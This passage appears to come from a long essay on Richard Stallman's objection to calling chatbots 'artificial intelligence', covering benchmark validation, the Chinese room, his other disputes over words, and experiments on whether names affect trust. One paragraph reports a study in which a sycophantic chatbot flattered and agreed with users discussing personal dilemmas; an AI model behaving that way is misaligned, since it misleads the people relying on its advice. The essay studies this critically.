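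Mancoridis and colleagues also point out that when a program classifies X-rays well, people conclude only that it will do well on similar X-rays, not that it understands vision. This is a difficulty for Stallman, who credits programs like this with real understanding. He can use the experimental results against LLMs, but if he adopts the researchers' strict standard for understanding, his own examples of understanding fail it too.

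### If a hornet recogniser passes, why not an LLM?

The GNU Project calls a tissue classifier intelligent because scientists have validated it. One commenter on Hacker News applied the same reasoning to chatbots, arguing that if validation shows real knowledge, then LLMs have it too, because developers put great effort into testing them against known answers and improving the match. The commenter thought that the project could avoid this conclusion only by assuming that nobody validates LLMs, which is false.

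By late 2026 the evidence for the commenter's side was strong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in eleven areas of theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one without AI. Each answer had to be a number that an AI system could not guess. The team gave the problems to "agents", which are LLMs with tools for jobs such as running code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 out of 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search it got 46. The team had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found that the mistakes were theirs and Astra's answers were correct.

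The weaker models sometimes failed in just the way Stallman would expect. On a problem about a black hole in four dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found a relevant paper about five dimensions and used its formulas unchanged, although the formulas didn't apply in four. Astra solved the problem. Stallman's description fits some LLMs better than others, which weakens his claim that they all share this limitation.

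Chandra and colleagues describe the test's limits. Each agent had only one attempt at the full set under each condition. The problems apply known techniques to new cases and do not require much originality. In the team's experience, agents also lack "taste": when asked to suggest research problems, they dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting.

Mathematics allows stricter validation than biologists get by testing a hornet recogniser on a sample of photographs and hoping that the rest are similar. AI agents have solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI settled in September 2026 with a proof that a computer can check. A proof checker examines every line and accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

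The checker validates the proof, though, not the system that wrote it. A program that printed random symbols until the checker accepted them would also deliver only valid proofs, but nobody would say that it understood mathematics. That program would never find a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, because there are too many wrong proofs to try, so something in the agents must have steered the search towards steps that worked. The result does not show whether this steering amounts to understanding.

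Proof checkers also weaken Stallman's complaint that LLMs don't notice their own mistakes. An LLM agent can submit a proof to a checker, read the error message and try again. Stallman could say that the checker noticed the mistake, not the LLM. But one part of EL found contradictions and another part revised its guesses, and he gives the whole program credit.

Stallman does not appear to have answered the objection from validation, but a reply can be reconstructed from his other statements. He tells people to use each recogniser only for the job it can do. The physics test consisted of well-defined questions with definite answers, whereas in conversation people ask a chatbot about anything, often vaguely, and usually nobody checks what it says. No sample of questions can represent this range of uses the way a few thousand photographs can represent a hornet recogniser's work. Success on the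 physics test therefore gives a lawyer no reason to trust a chatbot's list of court decisions.

This would be a good reply about trust, and it would support Stallman's practical warning, but it would not support step 2, because his definition counts understanding within a single domain. If validation is enough to show understanding, then GPT-6 Astra understands something about calculations in theoretical physics, and it is false that LLMs understand nothing. If validation shows only that a system is reliable, then both the objection and the case for the hornet recogniser fail.

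*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a middle position held by the researchers Yildirim and Paul, who credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge". By this they mean statistical connections that support useful predictions, without the grounded concepts that people have. The term would apply equally well to a hornet recogniser, so it gives no reason to call one system intelligent and not the other.

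### The Chinese room and the circuit program

Stallman might answer that tests of output are irrelevant because an LLM has no access to what words mean. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he couldn't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back the characters it prescribes. The answers look fluent to a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands none of them. He argued that a computer does nothing more than he does in the room, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

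*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, but every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad argued that symbols must at some point connect to something outside language, such as perception or action. An LLM trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the person with the dictionary.

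Both arguments apply to EL at least as well. A user typed in a description of a circuit, and EL matched the symbols against its rules and added new symbols. It had no instruments to measure the circuit itself. If someone had replaced "voltage" with "pressure" and "current" with "flow" throughout the program, it would have run as before, and a reader might have thought its output described water pipes. Searle could have done EL's work by hand in his room without ever having heard of electricity. If manipulating symbols is not understanding, EL understood nothing about circuits.

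Many philosophers and computer scientists reject Searle's conclusion. A common reply is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. People have argued about this for more than four decades. If Stallman uses Searle's reasoning against LLMs, he must also apply it to his own program.

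Requiring perception wouldn't separate the systems Stallman calls intelligent from chatbots either. A hornet recogniser works from photographs, so its output has some connection to actual hornets. But EL had no such connection to the circuits it analysed, and many of the strongest LLMs now process images and sound as well as text.

Stallman could distinguish EL from LLMs in a better way. EL's rules matched the behaviour of real circuits, so its symbols tracked the voltages and currents they stood for. He could say that an LLM's probabilities track only what people tend to write. This is a real difference between EL and a network trained purely to imitate text, and it may be close to what he means when he says that LLMs play with words. But on this view, understanding depends on how well a system's internal workings match its subject. Researchers can't infer that from a description of how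 LLMs choose their next word. They have to investigate each system and each subject, and the experiment with Texas and California is an early example of how they might do it.

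## How does this fit his other disputes over words, and do such disputes change anything?

Stallman was correcting people's vocabulary long before chatbots. He looks for an assumption built into a common term, asks who gains when people accept it, and refuses the term and offers another. By 2002 the GNU Project was objecting to the word "content" for books and films, arguing that it reduces them to filler for a box that makes money. Byfield (2007), in *Richard Stallman and the Connotations of Language*, noticed that most entries in *Words to Avoid* are about framing, or setting the terms of a debate to favour one side.

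Stallman's replacement terms, including "bullshit generator", also deliberately favour a side. The GNU Project suggests "FLOSS", for "free/libre and open source software", to anyone who wants to stay neutral between free software and open source, but says that people who want to show they stand for freedom shouldn't use a neutral term.

### "Open source"

In 1998 the programmer Eric Raymond phoned Stallman and asked him to start using a new term, "open source". Stallman told Hall that he had misgivings but couldn't immediately say what they were, so he promised to think about it. He knew that people could misinterpret "free", but after going through the material Raymond had sent, he decided that Raymond's group wanted to change the idea as well as the name, by playing down users' freedom. The next day he told Raymond that he would keep saying "free software".

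Stallman's account gives only one side of the dispute over "free software" and "open source." The two terms cover nearly the same programs, since Bruce Perens and others based the Open Source Definition on guidelines for free software. The disagreement is about why users' freedoms matter. Stallman considers a nonfree program an injustice. He says the open source camp appreciated the freedoms but defended developers' right to withhold them, which made "open source" easier for companies such as IBM to support. He objects to that term because it leaves out the ethical claim, and to "artificial intelligence" because it credits chatbots with intelligence he says they lack.

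By his own account, Stallman lost this dispute. He told Hall in August 2026 that most people have heard only of "open source" and believe he supports it, and that this was already true in the early 2000s. He also said that a growing share of the people who write to him support software freedom as a principle, but they are not a random sample of the public.

### The closest parallels to "AI"

*Words to Avoid* has dozens of entries. These are five of the best known:

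| Term | The GNU Project's objection | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| "Linux", for a whole operating system | Linux is only the kernel, the core program that manages the hardware, and the system is basically GNU with Linux added | "GNU/Linux" |
| "Intellectual property" | It lumps together copyright, patents and trademarks, and suggests that they are like physical property | The name of the particular law |
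| "Piracy" | It equates unapproved copying with attacking ships | "Unauthorized copying", or "sharing information with your neighbor" |
| "Digital rights management" (DRM) | The "rights" are restrictions on users | "Digital restrictions management" or "digital handcuffs" |
| "Cloud computing" | It has no coherent meaning | The name of the particular activity |

The project is clear that publishers gain from the terms "piracy" and "DRM". It argues that they used such propaganda to obtain laws against copying in most of the world. It is just as strict with its allies. Some opponents of DRM call it "digital locks", but the project points out that people usually hold the keys to their own locks, whereas DRM is a lock that someone else puts on you. When it supports a campaign against "digital locks", it conspicuously writes "digital handcuffs" instead.

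The dispute over "GNU/Linux" is different because Stallman's own project gains from the change. The project openly says it wants the credit, as well as a way to distinguish the whole system from the kernel.

"Cloud computing" looks more like "AI", because the project lists several different practices among its meanings. It considers storing data with an online service usually foolish, and doing your computing on a company's server (SaaSS) always wrong. It finds renting a server acceptable in some circumstances, and sees no particular ethical issue in reaching your own server from your phone. Someone who asks whether "the cloud" is a good idea is therefore asking several questions at once. Stallman similarly objects that "AI" groups ChatGPT with programs that recognise diseased tissue, when a verdict on the first shouldn't carry over to the second.

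"Intellectual property" is an even closer parallel. It groups unlike things together and implies something false about them. "Property" suggests that a copyright is like a house, just as "intelligence" suggests that a chatbot understands what it writes. "Cloud" is vague but doesn't suggest anything so specific.

Stallman wants people to drop "intellectual property" and "cloud computing" altogether, but he would keep "artificial intelligence" for some systems. In this respect it is more like "hacker". For the MIT programmers of the 1960s and 1970s, a hacker was someone who enjoyed playful cleverness. Around 1980, journalists began using the word for people who break into computers, whom Stallman calls "crackers". With both words, he is defending a meaning from his years at MIT against a more popular one. Programmers still use the older sense of "hacker", as in the name of the forum Hacker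 News, but most newspapers use the newer one.

Stallman's objection to calling chatbots "artificial intelligence" is a recent example of his long habit of disputing words. He keeps a second list of terms on his personal website, covering politics, medicine and other subjects. He asks readers to reserve "care" for relationships between people, not for companies and their products, much as he asked Hall to reserve "intelligence" for systems that qualify. He says "global heating" instead of "global warming", rejects "STEM" as a marketing buzzword, and will not say that someone who has died has "passed". He also has his own gender-neutral pronoun, "perse".

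### Which words people took up

Reliable figures on the use of the term "GNU/Linux" are hard to find. Debian, a widely used version of the system, calls itself Debian GNU/Linux, but Stallman had the FSF fund its development in the 1990s. On his website he says that people who appreciate his work stop him in stations and airports, and that some of them call the system "Linux" and think he advocates open source. If some of his admirers haven't adopted his terms, other people probably haven't either.

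Stallman's term "pretend intelligence" was less than a year old in late 2026, so it is early to judge its effect. Hall's site had reported the Georgia Tech talk in which he introduced it, but seven months later she still asked him about "AI models" and "AI systems".

Debian's developers argued over the term "AI" in April 2025, while discussing how the project's free software guidelines apply to AI models. *Re* (PEB, 2025), a reply on their mailing list, quotes part of the argument. One participant disliked the term "AIs" for the same sort of reason they disliked "intellectual property". Another suggested "LLM", because "AI" is much broader. Russ Allbery preferred "machine learning model", because the proposal would apply to many things that are not LLMs. Gunnar Wolf agreed, and dismissed "artificial intelligence" as "fluffy marketspeak". PEB joked that the term was quite accurate, since "the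 intelligence is totally artificial".

Several of these developers shared Stallman's dislike of the term, but they were drafting a rule and needed to specify what it covered. Allbery's choice is close to "machine learning systems", one of the neutral terms that *Words to Avoid* recommends. Nobody in the quoted exchange proposed "bullshit generator", which would be of little use in a rule about licensing.

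A duller name, "complex information processing", failed to catch on when the field began. Language Log quotes a post by Cosma Shalizi, who recalls that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, preferred it in 1956. Shalizi thinks it would have left people with many fewer myths. It might also have attracted less attention.

*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) is more hopeful about changing usage. Bender and Inie want people to describe what they use a system for, without words such as "think" or "understand". They concede that this may feel awkward, but argue that people learn language from one another and that an odd phrase can become normal if enough people keep using it. Stallman has insisted on "free software" for four decades without making it the usual term, so persistence alone doesn't seem to be enough.

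### Does the name make people trust chatbots?

Stallman could be right about the effect of the words even if he lost every argument over usage. Researchers can test step 4 of his argument, that people believe chatbots because of the name "artificial intelligence". He asks for this kind of evidence himself. On his website, he rejects the phrase "enslaved person" partly because he sees no evidence that it helps campaigns against slavery or bigotry.

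The most direct way to test whether a name matters is to change only the name. Markus Langer and colleagues did this before ChatGPT existed, in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021). They ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, using different names for automated decision-making systems. As Stallman would expect, people considered systems called "artificial intelligence" more competent than systems with some of the plainer names. But overall they put more trust in systems called an "algorithm" or a "statistical model".

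Later work also suggests that technical names inspire confidence. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, studied advice about stock prices and romantic attraction. In the larger of their two experiments, with 568 people, they measured how far people followed the advice:

Weight of Advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

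Suppose you guess that a share will cost $100, the system advises $120, and you change your answer to $105. You have moved $5 of the possible $20, so the weight you gave the advice is 0.25. People gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than to advice from a "chatbot" on both kinds of task. This shows that a name can change behaviour, but if "machine learning system" has the same effect as "algorithm", the neutral terms on Stallman's list could lead people to trust the systems more, which is awkward for him.

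The word "AI" can even make readers trust a text less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a nationally representative sample of UK adults judged information less accurate when a label attributed it to AI. The label also reduced their interest in the policy the text described, but did not significantly affect their support for it. However, the experiment compared text with and without an AI label, while Stallman's claim is about two names for the same machine.

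Some evidence supports him. In experiments on system failures, customers reacted more favourably to an error when the system was described as "AI" rather than "algorithmic". People who excuse a system's errors may well keep relying on it, which is close to what worries Stallman.

Other researchers have varied the whole description. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of fictional products, one described in human terms and one in mechanical terms, and asked which they would trust. Overall, people had no preference for the human terms. In the first of the two studies, though, descriptions of a product as something that thinks or knows did slightly better, and people choosing for themselves picked them about 57% of the time. "Intelligent" belongs to this category, so the result gives Stallman a little support.

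*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording on 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either LLMs or recommendation systems. One version of the LLM text said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors.

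Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A single reading could still change people's minds. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI, and their opinion of its effect on society clearly worsened, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000.

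This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a few humanlike verbs quickly distort public opinion, but less of one for Stallman. Both versions of the LLM text contained the term "AI", and the survey didn't ask whether people would believe a chatbot's answers. One session also couldn't reproduce the years of repetition that he blames. Bender and Inie, who both worked on the 2024 study, still wrote in January 2026 that humanlike language "promotes misplaced trust". They may be right about long exposure, but their own experiment gives them little support.

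A chatbot's manner may matter more than its name. Cheng (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, analysed over 12,000 responses from Americans and found that people's metaphors for AI, and how warm and humanlike they thought it was, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in their trust. This is a correlation and doesn't show where those impressions came from. Bender and Inie point out that companies also encourage such impressions by giving chatbots a conversational interface and having them write "I". A new name wouldn't change those design choices.

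There is also evidence on Stallman's other remedy, a mandatory warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A label that disclosed only that the chatbot was AI made no measurable difference. Labels that warned of its sycophancy lowered trust in it by only a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation, and had limited effect on how far its advice influenced people. Stallman's proposed label, which would tell readers not to believe the text, is more like these specific warnings, so people might agree with it and still follow the advice.

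### What a private definition costs

The main practical objection to Stallman's campaign is that a word is useful only if other people share its meaning. If a law required inspections of "artificial intelligence" and the courts adopted his definition, a hornet recogniser would need an inspection but ChatGPT would not. Disputing words also hinders conversation. When Hall asked about open AI models, Stallman objected at length to both "AI" and "open" before he discussed the models.

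Stallman replies that using the word is not neutral. He told an audience at Georgia Tech that anyone who calls LLMs "AI" is "endorsing the claim that they are intelligent". This is false as a general rule about names. People who say "guinea pig" aren't endorsing the claim that the animal is a pig, because everyone knows it's only a name. His reply works better if many listeners still take "intelligence" literally.

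LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, explain how a company could profit from such listeners without lying. In what they call "glosslighting", a speaker uses a familiar word that has a narrow technical definition, lets the audience hear the everyday meaning, and claims to have meant the technical one if anyone objects. One of their examples is a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets an LLM to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

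LaCroix and colleagues count a use of a term as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even if nobody intends the confusion. This account is better than Stallman's, which is about endorsement, because it explains why a computer scientist can use "AI" harmlessly among colleagues while an advertiser misleads customers with it. They support it by analysing examples, but they don't measure what audiences believe.

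Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that protesters who attack "AI" as one powerful thing reinforce the picture that companies use to sell it. Stallman reserves the term for systems that understand something, but Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that it refers to any coherent class of technologies. They also mention a proposed replacement, SALAMI ("Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences"), but object that it makes the research sound necessarily systematic.

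Stallman's GNU Project used to condemn "software as a service", until it found that people disagreed about which activities the phrase covered. It switched to "Service as a Software Substitute", noting as one advantage that nobody had used the term before, "so our definition is the only one". By that reasoning, Stallman has a better chance with "pretend intelligence" than with a new definition of "artificial intelligence", which millions of people already use in their own way.
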